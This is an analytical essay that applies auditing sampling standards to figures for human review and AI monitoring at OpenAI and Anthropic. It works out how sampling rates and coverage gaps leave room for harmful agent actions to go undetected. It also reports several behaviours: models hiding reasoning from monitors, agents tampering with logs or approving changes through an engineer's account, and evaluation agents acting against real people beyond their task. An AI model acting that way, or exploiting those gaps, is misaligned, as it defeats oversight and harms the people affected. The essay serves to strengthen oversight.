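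OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes more direct tests: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. It also describes four automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigation, followed by a human response. If a problem has to pass through every layer before a person sees it, the layers are a single procedure in the sense of paragraph .36. If each of the four layers passed on 90% of the real problems that reach it, a person would see 66% of them.

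OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, fell outside the monitor, and that it was working to close the gap. If traffic means trajectories, that could be up to 20,000 of the 20 million, or 20 times the number of alerts sent to people. Work from custom setups is also unlikely to be typical of the rest.

The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research have since made their own estimates. Each placed a researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only GPT-5.5 and models of equal or greater strength. That traffic includes more than coding, and *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) puts the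 figure at 99.2% for the agents of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Codex figure is more comparable to the 99.9%, though the two come from different months and may not count quite the same traffic.

Traffic can be eligible for monitoring without being monitored. From May to July, the monitor skipped the points at which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. METR estimated that this left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored until OpenAI fixed the problem during the review. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was also eligible in those months, the monitor was checking about 89% of all Codex traffic.

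## Selecting items and drawing conclusions about the rest

Clean results from checking 89% of Codex's traffic are weak evidence about the other 11%. Most of the unchecked traffic came from the points at which agents condense their memory, so it may well differ from the rest.

A small random sample can support a firmer conclusion about the rest than a much larger sample chosen another way. If a team reads 1,000 of its million agent runs (a coverage of 0.1%), picked at random, and finds no serious problems, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its runs have one. Another team might read 900,000 of its million runs and skip the ones its engineers find tedious. That team knows more about its runs in total, but its reading can't rule out a serious problem in every one of the 100,000 it skipped.

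Projection means extending a sample's result to all the items the sample was drawn from. It is a different claim from review coverage, and it depends on how the sample was selected.

### How auditors pick items

Appendix 4 of IAASA's edition of ISA 530 describes the main methods of selecting items. The simplest is random selection, in which the auditor numbers the items and picks among them with a random number generator. Every item then has a known chance of selection, which allows the auditor to calculate sampling risk.

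Systematic selection uses a fixed interval. To pick 60 runs from 3,000, the auditor divides 3,000 by 60 to get an interval of 50, starts at a random run among the first 50, and takes every 50th run after that. The auditor first has to rule out patterns in the list that match the interval. For example, if a scheduler launches agents in batches of 50 and the last agent in each batch only summarizes what the others did, the sample will contain either only summaries or none.

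In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a structured technique while trying to avoid conscious bias, such as passing over items that are hard to find. ISA 530 doesn't allow this method for statistical sampling, because each item's chance of being selected is unknown. The PCAOB accepts it for tests of details in paragraph .24. Paragraph .39, on tests of controls, mentions only random-based selection, though as one method among others. A team with an electronic log has little reason to select haphazardly, because random selection takes almost no effort and a person scrolling through the log will probably avoid the longest runs.

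Block selection means taking a group of neighboring items, such as everything the agents did on one Tuesday. Neighboring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere, so a block is rarely a sound basis for a conclusion about the whole population. If most of Tuesday's runs came from one project, the team has learned mostly about that project and little about the others.

### Items that look suspicious

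A team that wants to find problems should read the runs that look worst, but it can't treat them as typical. Suppose a monitor ranks 100,000 runs by how concerning they look, and people read the top 50 and find serious problems in 20. Projecting that 40% to all the runs would give 40,000 with serious problems, which isn't a credible estimate because the team picked those 50 for looking bad.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If people find nothing wrong in the top 50 runs, the team may conclude that the other 99,950 are fine. That could be reasonable if the ranking is good, but the support would come from the evidence for the ranking, because the 50 runs are not a sample of the rest.

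Auditors keep the items they examine in full separate from those they sample. Under paragraph .26 of AS 2315, the auditor counts the errors in the fully examined items without projecting them, projects the sample's errors to the items the sample was drawn from, and adds the two figures. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items, and projects $60,000 for the population.

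The team could do the same by also reading 500 of the remaining 99,950 runs, chosen at random. If one of the 500 is bad, the team would project about 200 bad runs among the remaining runs, or 220 including the 20 it already found. Unlike the 40,000, this figure does estimate the number of bad runs in the whole population, though only roughly, since one bad run in 500 is compatible with about 5 to 1,100 among the rest.

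ISA 530 allows an auditor to treat a deviation as an anomaly, meaning one that doesn't represent the population, only in "extremely rare circumstances". Under paragraph 13, the auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that the deviation doesn't affect the rest of the population. If an engineer blames the one bad run in a sample on an unusual prompt, for example, the team would have to check whether other runs had the same prompt.

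### Sixty items without a deviation

In a test of controls, the deviation rate in the sample is also the projected rate for the population, so projecting the result takes no calculation. Determining how far the true rate could be from the projected rate is harder.

In paragraph .41, the PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who has a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and tests a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. The PCAOB doesn't show the calculation behind these conclusions.

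If the true deviation rate is 5%, each randomly chosen item has a 95% chance of having no deviation. The chance that a sample of 60 has none is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and a higher true rate makes that less likely. The chance of exactly one deviation is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59, or about 14.5%, so the chance of one or fewer is about 19%.

| Deviations in 60 items | Rate in the sample | Chance of this many or fewer if the true rate is 5% |
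|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 65% |

The PCAOB's example does not cover a sample with exactly one deviation. A footnote to paragraph .37 suggests that an auditor might accept a 5% to 10% risk of relying too much on a control. With one deviation in 60 items, the risk is 19%, which is too high. The sample's deviation rate of 1.7% is well below the tolerable rate of 5%, but 60 items are too few to establish that the population's rate is also below 5%. An auditor who wants to allow for one deviation at a 5% risk needs a sample of 93.

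The 4.6% is the chance of getting a clean sample if the true rate is 5%, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the true rate is 5% or more. Suppose that, out of 100 teams, 90 leave exactly 5% of their changes unreviewed and 10 review everything. About 4 of the 90 will draw a clean sample, and so will all 10 of the others. Nearly 30% of the clean samples therefore come from teams that leave 5% of their changes unreviewed.

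The test is also hard on good teams, because a team that leaves only 1% of its changes unreviewed has a 45% chance of at least one deviation in a sample of 60. ISA 530 lets an auditor respond to a disappointing sample by extending it, which keeps the deviations already found. Discarding the sample and drawing a new one drops those deviations. If redrawing is allowed, a team that leaves 5% of its changes unreviewed has about a 38% chance of getting at least one clean sample of 60 in ten tries.

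### Population size and rare events

None of these calculations uses the size of the population. This is a slight simplification, because when an auditor never picks the same item twice, each pick leaves fewer items to choose from. The effect is large only when the sample is a large part of the population.

| Items in the population | Chance of no deviations in a sample of 60 if 5% of items have one |
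|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6% |

ISA 530 lists the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. Sixty items drawn from a million cover 0.006% of the population, yet they give about as much information about the deviation rate as 60 items drawn from 10,000.

However, a rate is the wrong measure when a single event could do serious harm. If 60 runs sampled from a million are all clean, almost 50,000 of the million could still be bad. A team might accept that many if the bad runs were changes that nobody reviewed, but it would hardly accept that many break-ins.

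If the team wants to know whether even ten bad runs exist, the number of runs it has to read grows in proportion to the population. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten, it has to read about 26% of all its runs, because the chance of missing all ten is then about 0.74^10, or 0.05. That is 260,000 runs out of a million, or 2.6 million out of ten million. If there is only one bad run, the team has to read 95% of all its runs to have the same chance of finding it.

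Anthropic's break-ins were events of this kind. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. If each incident was in a single transcript, a random sample would have needed about 77 million transcripts for an even chance of including at least one incident. A random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance.

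Narrowing the population helps, but not enough to make a small sample useful. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the first review, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. Even there, on the same assumption, a sample of 60 would have had about one chance in 800 of including any of the three incidents. The sample would have needed about 29,000 transcripts for an even chance. For events this rare, it makes more sense to run an automated check on every item and have people read what it flags, though the team can't project their findings to the rest of the population.

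### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Bodkin and colleagues proposed audits of researchers' understanding and calculated how many randomly chosen contributions the auditors would have to examine to have a given chance of finding at least one failure. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last two use the same formula with lower failure rates.

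| Failure rate | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

All nine figures are correct, though two are correct only after rounding. At a failure rate of 25%, 8 audits give an 89.99% chance of finding a failure, and 16 give just under 99%. The calculation is the PCAOB's in reverse. A 90% chance of finding a failure is a 10% chance of a clean sample, so 45 items without a deviation would satisfy an auditor who has a tolerable rate of 5% and accepts a 10% risk.

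Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. That is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, their main concern, but at a failure rate of 5% it would find a failure only 58% of the time. They acknowledge that when failures are rare, auditors need to look for signs of trouble instead of relying on chance. They also want auditors to choose some contributions at random, either across the whole organization or within each part of it, so that results are comparable over time. That seems right, provided that auditors report the random and targeted selections separately.

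The table assumes that failures are independent, which matters if the auditors choose teams instead of individual contributions. Suppose they pick nine teams at random and audit five contributions from each, 45 in total. If each team understands either all of its work or none of it, the 45 audits give only as much information as nine, and the chance of finding at least one failure at a 5% failure rate falls from 90% to 37%.

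The proposal lets auditors cancel an audit while preparing it, for example because the records already show that people understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly don't allow this for contributions chosen at random. If auditors dropped the ones that looked well understood, the failure rate among the rest would be too high to project to the population.

### Projecting from strata

An auditor can divide a population into strata, which are groups of items that share a characteristic, and sample each stratum separately. This can reduce the total sample size, because items within a stratum vary less. It also lets the auditor put more effort into the strata where the risk is greater.

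Under Appendix 1 of ISA 530, the auditor can project a stratum's results only to the items in that stratum. In its example, 20% of the items in an account make up 90% of the value. An auditor who samples only from those items can reach a conclusion about the 90%, but needs other evidence about the remaining 10% unless it is too small to matter. Under the PCAOB's footnote 5, an auditor who samples several strata projects the results for each one separately and then adds them.

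Suppose a team has 10,000 changes to critical systems and 90,000 other changes, and samples 100 of each. It finds 2 unreviewed changes in the first sample and 10 in the second.

| Stratum | Changes | Unreviewed in a sample of 100 | Projected unreviewed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | 10,000 | 2 | 200 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 12 of 200 | 9,200 (9.2%) |

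Pooling the samples gives 12 out of 200, or 6%, which is much too low. Critical changes make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population, so their good result gets too much weight. Each sampled critical change represents 100 changes, while each of the others represents 900. The team could have pooled the results safely if it had sampled the same fraction of each stratum, but it would then have examined only 20 critical changes out of 200.

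### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a monitoring system that samples different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates. thezvi quotes a condensed version of the description, and ai.rud.is lists the same five rates in a table. One monitor reads only completions, and another reads prompts and completions. A scaffold is software that lets a model work as an agent, and API traffic is the requests that programs send to the model.

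The last two columns show how many harmful items of each kind there must be for a monitor to have a 50% or 90% chance of examining at least one, if it samples each item independently. They use the formula from the audit table.

| Traffic | Share sampled | Items for a 50% chance | Items for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking from the most common agent scaffolds | All | 1 | 1 |
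| Potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding scaffolds | 25% | 3 | 9 |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | 14 | 45 |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 347 | 1,151 |
| All traffic, though not consistently | 0.02% | 3,466 | 11,512 |

The figure of 347 comes from 0.998^347, which is just under one half. A monitor may examine an item without flagging it, so 347 is the minimum number of items needed for at least an even chance of detection.

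One of the report's main arguments, as the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* summarizes it, is that a model that took harmful actions would probably try many times, many of those attempts would fall on monitored traffic, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one and respond. If a model makes ten attempts, the chance that a monitor examines at least one is 94% at a sampling rate of 25% and 2% at a rate of 0.2%. The argument is fairly strong for common coding agents, but for the traffic sampled at 0.2% it works only if the model tries hundreds of times. Anthropic limits the argument to reversible threats, which is sensible because a model needs to succeed only once to do something irreversible.

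The sampling unit also affects the chance of examining a harmful completion. If a run contains 50 harmful completions and the monitor samples each completion separately at 0.2%, it has about a 10% chance of examining at least one. If it samples whole runs at that rate, the chance is 0.2% however many harmful completions the run contains. The low rates may also apply to less agent work than the table suggests. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the tokens from agent scaffolds eventually reach the monitor that reads prompts, presumably because each new prompt repeats the earlier steps.

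Findings from these samples need to be weighted by sampling rate before they are added. If the monitor confirmed 30 problems in the traffic sampled at 25% and 2 in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the projected totals would be 120 and 1,000, even though coding agents would look like the main concern from the raw counts. The second projection is very uncertain, since 2 findings are compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600 problems, but treating them as minor would still be a mistake. The categories in the table also overlap, so Anthropic would have to work out each item's overall chance of selection, or assign every item to one stratum, before projecting totals.

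The commentary on ai.rud.is also says that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. It cites no passage for this, and the claim is doubtful. By its own account, the main reason for the higher rating was a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two of the 19 actions in that test came from an OpenAI model, whose traffic Anthropic's monitors would not have covered.

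The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened during evaluations. The contents list of Anthropic's August report has a separate section for monitoring during training and evaluations, which suggests the rates for ordinary internal use may not apply there. On August 31, Anthropic gave no rate for the sample of evaluation transcripts it had checked. The 0.2% figure may be right for some of the incidents, but it is best treated as the commentator's own claim.

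People read far fewer trajectories than the monitors process. A second stage filters the monitors' findings and passes the most concerning to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. That is a sensible use of their time, but because these trajectories were selected for being suspicious, nobody can project the results to the rest. If the researchers find 5 serious problems in a week, Anthropic still doesn't know how common such problems are.

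With little extra work, Anthropic could estimate how common serious problems are in the logged runs that nobody reads. The researchers would choose 10 of the 50 trajectories they read each week at random from all logged runs, without filtering. If they found no serious problems in the 60 trajectories read over six weeks, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its logged runs had one. After a year and 520 clean trajectories, that limit would fall to just under 0.6%. This sample wouldn't find a rare break-in, and it wouldn't cover runs that Anthropic doesn't log.

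## Whether audit reasoning applies to AI work

Auditors developed their rules for invoices and payments, so applying them to code and agent runs takes an argument. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders rely on figures for human review that they cannot check.
2. Such a figure means something only for a stated set of items and a stated unit.
3. AI work leaves records from which someone can list that set.
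4. Human review is a procedure, and someone can test whether people carried it out.

Organizations that report human review of AI output should meet requirements like those for auditors. They should define the population, check that the list of items in it is complete, specify the sampling unit, and count missing evidence as a deviation.

The premises are descriptive, so they don't by themselves establish what organizations should do. The argument also needs the premise that anyone who invites people to rely on a figure owes them an explanation of what it covers. Few people would reject that premise, at least for figures that matter.

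Audit reasoning also fits AI work imperfectly because auditing standards bind the auditor, not the company that publishes the accounts. Under paragraph .11 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the company makes assertions, for example that its recorded transactions took place and that its accounts include every transaction they should, and the auditor tests them. A company that announces 90% human review makes two similar assertions, that the reviews took place and that the count omits no AI-written code. If it applied audit standards to that figure, it would be testing its own assertions. The figure would be more reliable, but the exercise wouldn't be an audit, because an auditor gives more weight to evidence from a knowledgeable independent source than to evidence from inside the company alone.

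### Figures that companies volunteer

Most published review figures are voluntary and informal, such as one an executive mentions in an interview or an engineer includes in a blog post. Audit requirements would be excessive for such remarks, and a company that faces heavy requirements only if it publishes a figure may well decide not to publish one.

This is a good objection to regulating casual remarks, but people may rely on a figure even if a company published it casually. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that policymakers may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, and that little data exists on, for example, how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. With so little other data, outsiders are likely to give a published review rate more weight than the company intended.

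There are also options between publishing and keeping quiet. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies' non-public information and publish their conclusions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and considers the top two not yet feasible. An outside audit of a review figure today would therefore depend heavily on the company's own information.

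The objection does not refute the first premise for figures that support a decision, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. For a figure in a blog post, the premise supports only the much lighter requirement of naming the set and the unit, which takes about a sentence.

### Figures that are useful only as trends

The second premise is close to arithmetic, since a percentage needs a denominator. But someone could reply that a badly defined figure is still useful for tracking a trend. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy can still show whether a diet is working. If a company calculates its review rate in the same rough way each quarter, a fall from 90% to 70% is worth knowing even if nobody is sure what either number covers.

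An error in a published review rate distorts the trend only if the error changes over time. Suppose a company's log captures 90% of its AI-written changes in the first quarter but only 60% in the second, because engineers have started using a new tool that doesn't write to the log. In both quarters, people review 90% of the logged changes and none of the others. The published rate stays at 90% while the true rate falls from 81% to 54%.

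AI tools and the way people use them change within months, so trends may be less reliable than in a business that changes slowly. The objection doesn't undermine the second premise, but that premise doesn't settle which set or unit to choose, and a well-defined figure can still be irrelevant. A review rate for a whole company gives little information about the few systems where a mistake would be serious.

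### Accounting records and AI logs

The third premise faces a harder problem, because accounting records come with protections that AI logs mostly lack.

Suppose a company buys $10,000 of steel on credit. Under double entry, its bookkeeper records the purchase twice, as an increase in inventory and as an increase in what the company owes. The books won't balance if the bookkeeper forgets one entry, but they will if the bookkeeper forgets both. Even then, the supplier has its own record of the sale and will expect payment. When the company pays, its bank has a record too.

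When an agent edits a file on the company's own server, no outside party produces a matching record, such as an invoice. Only one logging system records the edit, and if it fails to, no unbalanced total or complaint reveals the missing entry. The agent also writes part of the record, since a trajectory includes its reasoning and its summary of what it did, and an auditor would be uneasy about a ledger written partly by the person under investigation.

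| | Company accounts | Logs of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside records | Customers, suppliers and banks keep their own | Often none, though a model provider's bills or an outside system's access logs may help |
| Internal cross-check | Double entry | Usually none, unless the company keeps a second record from a separate source |
| Who notices an omission | A supplier who hasn't been paid | Possibly nobody |
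| Who writes the record | Employees and accounting software | Logging software, and partly the agent |
| Detail | Dates, amounts and parties | Potentially every step of the work |

However, accounting evidence is less independent than it appears in the table. Bank statements, customers' orders and carriers' shipping records often reach the auditor as electronic files from the audited company, which could have changed them. To address this, the PCAOB recently added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, which requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls over it.

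Audit firms found the new paragraph hard to interpret. In July 2025, their association, the CAQ, asked the PCAOB to delay the effective date (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The PCAOB kept the date but softened the requirement. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone made the information unreliable by modifying it.

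Auditors thus accept outside evidence that arrives through the company, provided they understand how it arrived and tampering is very unlikely. To meet the same standard for its AI logs, a company would have to show that its agents can't edit, delete or switch off the logs of their own work. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluator METR, argues for treating everything an AI system writes as untrusted input, and for protecting the systems that record it as critical to security. However, Rein also finds that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that those involved in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their logs.

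AI records are better than accounts in one respect, because they can include the steps that led to a result, while no auditor has a step-by-step transcript of how a bookkeeper arrived at an entry. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems generate extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. They add that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents, whereas for people it would be neither practical nor socially acceptable.

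The third premise therefore holds only under certain conditions. Someone can list the set if the company records its agents' work in a system the agents can't affect, and keeps a second record from another source to compare against the first. The premise is false for work that nobody logged, such as the agent runs that ended in deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

### Reasoning that is missing from the record

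Even a complete list may give a reviewer less and less to read. Models often work through a problem in writing before they act, and people and automated monitors use this text to understand what an agent is doing and why. On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that such text is becoming less dependable as evidence.

The AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models and finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

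In one test, the institute measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of problem difficulty, not of how long the models took.

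The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no data on how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the same view. It examines the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning, and later training by trial and error can strengthen their control over what the reasoning contains. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder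 to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

An agent that solves a problem silently still starts, uses tokens, calls tools and stops, and software outside the agent can record all of that, so the list of runs is no shorter. But a reviewer can learn less from each run. The nearest accounting equivalent is a file of payments with dates and amounts but no invoices. An auditor could count the payments and draw a sample from them, but would struggle to say what the company had bought.

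A company could therefore review 90% of its trajectories two years running and understand much less of its agents' work in the second year. This loss of understanding matters most for claims about what agents do, and less for claims about production code, because a reviewer can read the code itself. It also weakens an OpenAI researcher's defense of the company's monitoring. The researcher argued in March that models seemed unable to control what their reasoning revealed.

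Reading trajectories may still be useful. In May, AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. But in the same month, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, that the foundations of those techniques were likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in a follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

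### Review as a testable procedure

The fourth premise treats review as a procedure that people either carried out or didn't. One objection is that reviews vary too much in quality for this to mean anything. A test that counts a quick glance at a change the same as a careful hour spent on it seems to measure the wrong thing.

Auditors test separately whether people performed a review and whether it worked. Under AS 1105, watching reviewers work gives evidence only about that moment, and people may review more carefully while someone is watching. Having a second engineer reread approved changes, which auditors call reperformance, gives more direct evidence.

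Reperformance can't reveal errors that both reviewers miss, and this limit matters more for AI work than for accounts. Suppose the first reviewer of a set of changes misses 40% of the serious bugs because nobody on the team understands bugs of that kind. A second reviewer from the same team will miss them too, and the company will conclude that the first reviewer missed nothing. An auditor can recalculate the right answer for many accounting entries, but there may be no answer to compare a new research result with. Chan and colleagues warn that people may find AI errors harder to notice, and that automated research could produce results that are hard to understand, for instance because they use novel mathematics.

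Someone can test whether people performed a review, but tests of how well they did it may only compare one fallible reader with another.

A second objection is that monetary errors can be added together, while AI failures may be rare and severe. In a test of details, the auditor decides how much misstatement an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. If that amount is $50,000, ten overstatements of $3,000 may be acceptable, because dollars are interchangeable and the errors total $30,000.

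When agents cause harm in some runs, their harmless runs don't offset it. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents used their internet access this way in only a small number of runs. AISI still paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its security.

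The objection is correct about tolerable rates, but auditors don't claim that sampling suits every risk. In paragraph .07 of AS 2315, the PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision. If those factors don't justify accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". Under paragraph .27, which covers tests of details, the auditor also considers the nature and cause of each misstatement, and fraud ordinarily calls for a broader response than a mistake. An auditor who followed that reasoning would do more about an attack on a stranger's server than record it as one deviation in 10,000.

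A tolerable rate still makes sense for missed reviews, because a team that skips 200 reviews has roughly twice the problem of a team that skips 100. When a failure is so severe that even one is too many, audit reasoning still applies, but it supports checking everything rather than sampling.

### Software that examines every item

Audit firms already have software that reads every invoice a company issues, and AI developers have monitors that read nearly every agent run. If software can check everything, sampling and its rules about populations and units may look obsolete.

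The PCAOB has amended AS 1105 and AS 2301 to address technology-assisted analysis in audits, meaning the use of software tools to analyze information in electronic form. The board adopted the amendments in June 2024, and the SEC approved them that August. They apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For a company with a calendar fiscal year, the first audit under the new rules is the one for 2026, which is now under way.

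The board explains its reasons in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). Its research had found auditors applying these tools to entire populations of transactions, and its investor advisers worried that auditors would rely too much on information the company produced. Apart from adding paragraph .10A, the main changes are these:

- When an auditor's test picks out items for further investigation, the auditor should determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.
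- An auditor who tests only specific items in an account should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest.
- An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes should achieve each of them.
- The standard now puts more emphasis on controls over information technology, and on whether the information is detailed enough for the test.

The amendments don't require auditors to use such tools, and they don't address auditors' use of AI.

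An auditor who tests every item needs a defined population just as much as one who tests 60 items, because the population determines what counts as every item. AS 1105 lists three ways to select items for testing: all of them, specific ones, or a sample. Under paragraph .24, selecting all items means testing the entire population of items in an account or of occurrences of a control, or an entire stratum of either. The PCAOB gives automated procedures as one example of when an auditor might do this.

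During the rulemaking, some commenters asked whether an auditor would be finished if software compared every quantity a company invoiced with the quantity it shipped and found no mismatches. The PCAOB would not confirm this, saying that the auditor might still need to examine a sample of information the company received from outside, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

Suppose a company has 50,000 invoices, 400 of them for fictitious sales, and someone has forged a shipping record for each fictitious sale. Software that matches invoices to shipping records finds a match for all 50,000. If the auditor then picks 300 invoices at random and looks for the customers' payments, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one fictitious sale. The small sample is more useful than the full test because it draws on evidence the forger didn't control. Neither test would find a real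 sale that was missing from both the invoices and the shipping records.

For human review, the objection is partly right. If a company has a complete list of its merged changes, software can check every one for an approval that someone other than the author recorded before the merge. Sampling 100 changes to estimate how many have such an approval would waste effort. But if an agent has been approving changes through an engineer's account, those changes will also pass the check. To find them, someone has to compare at least some of the approvals with a record the agent couldn't have produced, such as a log of the engineer's use of a physical security key.

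A monitor's reading doesn't count as human review, and people's time is limited. A company that merges 40,000 AI-written changes a quarter can have software look up every approval overnight, but it may have only enough engineers to reread 200 of the changes and check for anything the reviewers missed. It should choose those 200 at random from the complete list.

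## What a report on human review of AI work would have to state

A company can define its population, check its list, draw a proper sample, and then publish only "90%". Its readers can't tell whether it did any of that work. The auditing standards don't solve this problem, because they govern what auditors do and what they keep in their files. An ordinary audit report doesn't tell shareholders how many invoices the auditor sampled or where the list came from.

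Shareholders can manage without those details because the auditor is independent and a regulator inspects the auditor's work. A company that reports its own review rate lacks these safeguards, so it needs to explain more about how it reached that rate. Publishing the items below is an adaptation of audit practice, even where the standards require the underlying work. In the last column, "adaptation" marks anything that neither the standards nor the AICPA guide requires.

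| Item | What the company would state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim that the figure supports, and any target the company set in advance | ISA 530, 6; AS 2315, .17 and .31 |
| Population and period | Which AI-written work the claim covers, and between which dates | ISA 530, 5(b); AS 2315, .17 and .39. The threshold for "AI-written" is an adaptation |
| Exclusions | What the company left out, why, and how much of it there was | Adaptation |
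| Source of the list | Which system produced the list | AICPA guide |
| Completeness test | Which other record the company compared with the list, and how many missing items it found | ISA 500 and AS 1105 |
| Unit | What counts as one item, and its typical size | AICPA guide. Giving the size is an adaptation |
| Meaning of "reviewed" | Who reads what, by when, and what record they leave | ISA 530, A5 and A6, on defining a deviation. The wording is an adaptation |
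| Selection | Whether the company counted everything or sampled, and how it picked the sample | ISA 530, 8; AS 2315, .24 and .39 |
| Result by stratum | Separate results for work that carries different risks | ISA 530, Appendix 1; AS 2315, footnote 5 |
| Uncertainty | A range for the true figure, and what the range leaves out | Both standards require auditors to consider sampling risk. Publishing a range is an adaptation |
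| Changes since the last report | New tools, rules or methods, and the new result by the old method | Adaptation |

Readers need to know the size of the exclusions to work out what the figure would be without them. If they are told only that the company "excluded test code", they can't tell whether this changed the figure by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

The company should settle the purpose, population, unit and meaning of "reviewed" before it sees any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI audits and call it pre-registration, after the scientific practice of recording questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. A company could file a dated page recording these choices with its board before the quarter ends.

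### From 90% to 78%

Suppose a company's review system lists 40,000 AI-written changes that went live between July and September. Of these, 36,000 have a recorded approval, so the company reports that people review 90% of its AI-written changes.

An engineer then compares the list with the production servers' access logs, which a different team keeps. The logs contain 1,500 changes that are not on the list. Agents made these changes directly on the live systems, and nobody reviewed them.

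Next, the engineer picks 60 of the 36,000 approvals at random, looks for evidence that a person read the change, and finds none for 6 of them. If 10% of all the approvals lack such evidence, about 3,600 don't count as reviews.

| Calculation | Reviewed changes | All changes | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals on the company's list | 36,000 | 40,000 | 90% |
| Including changes found in the access logs | 36,000 | 41,500 | 86.7% |
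| Allowing for approvals without evidence of reading | about 32,400 | 41,500 | about 78% |

The missing changes lower the figure by about three points, and the doubtful approvals by almost nine. The second correction is based on only 60 items, so it needs a confidence interval.

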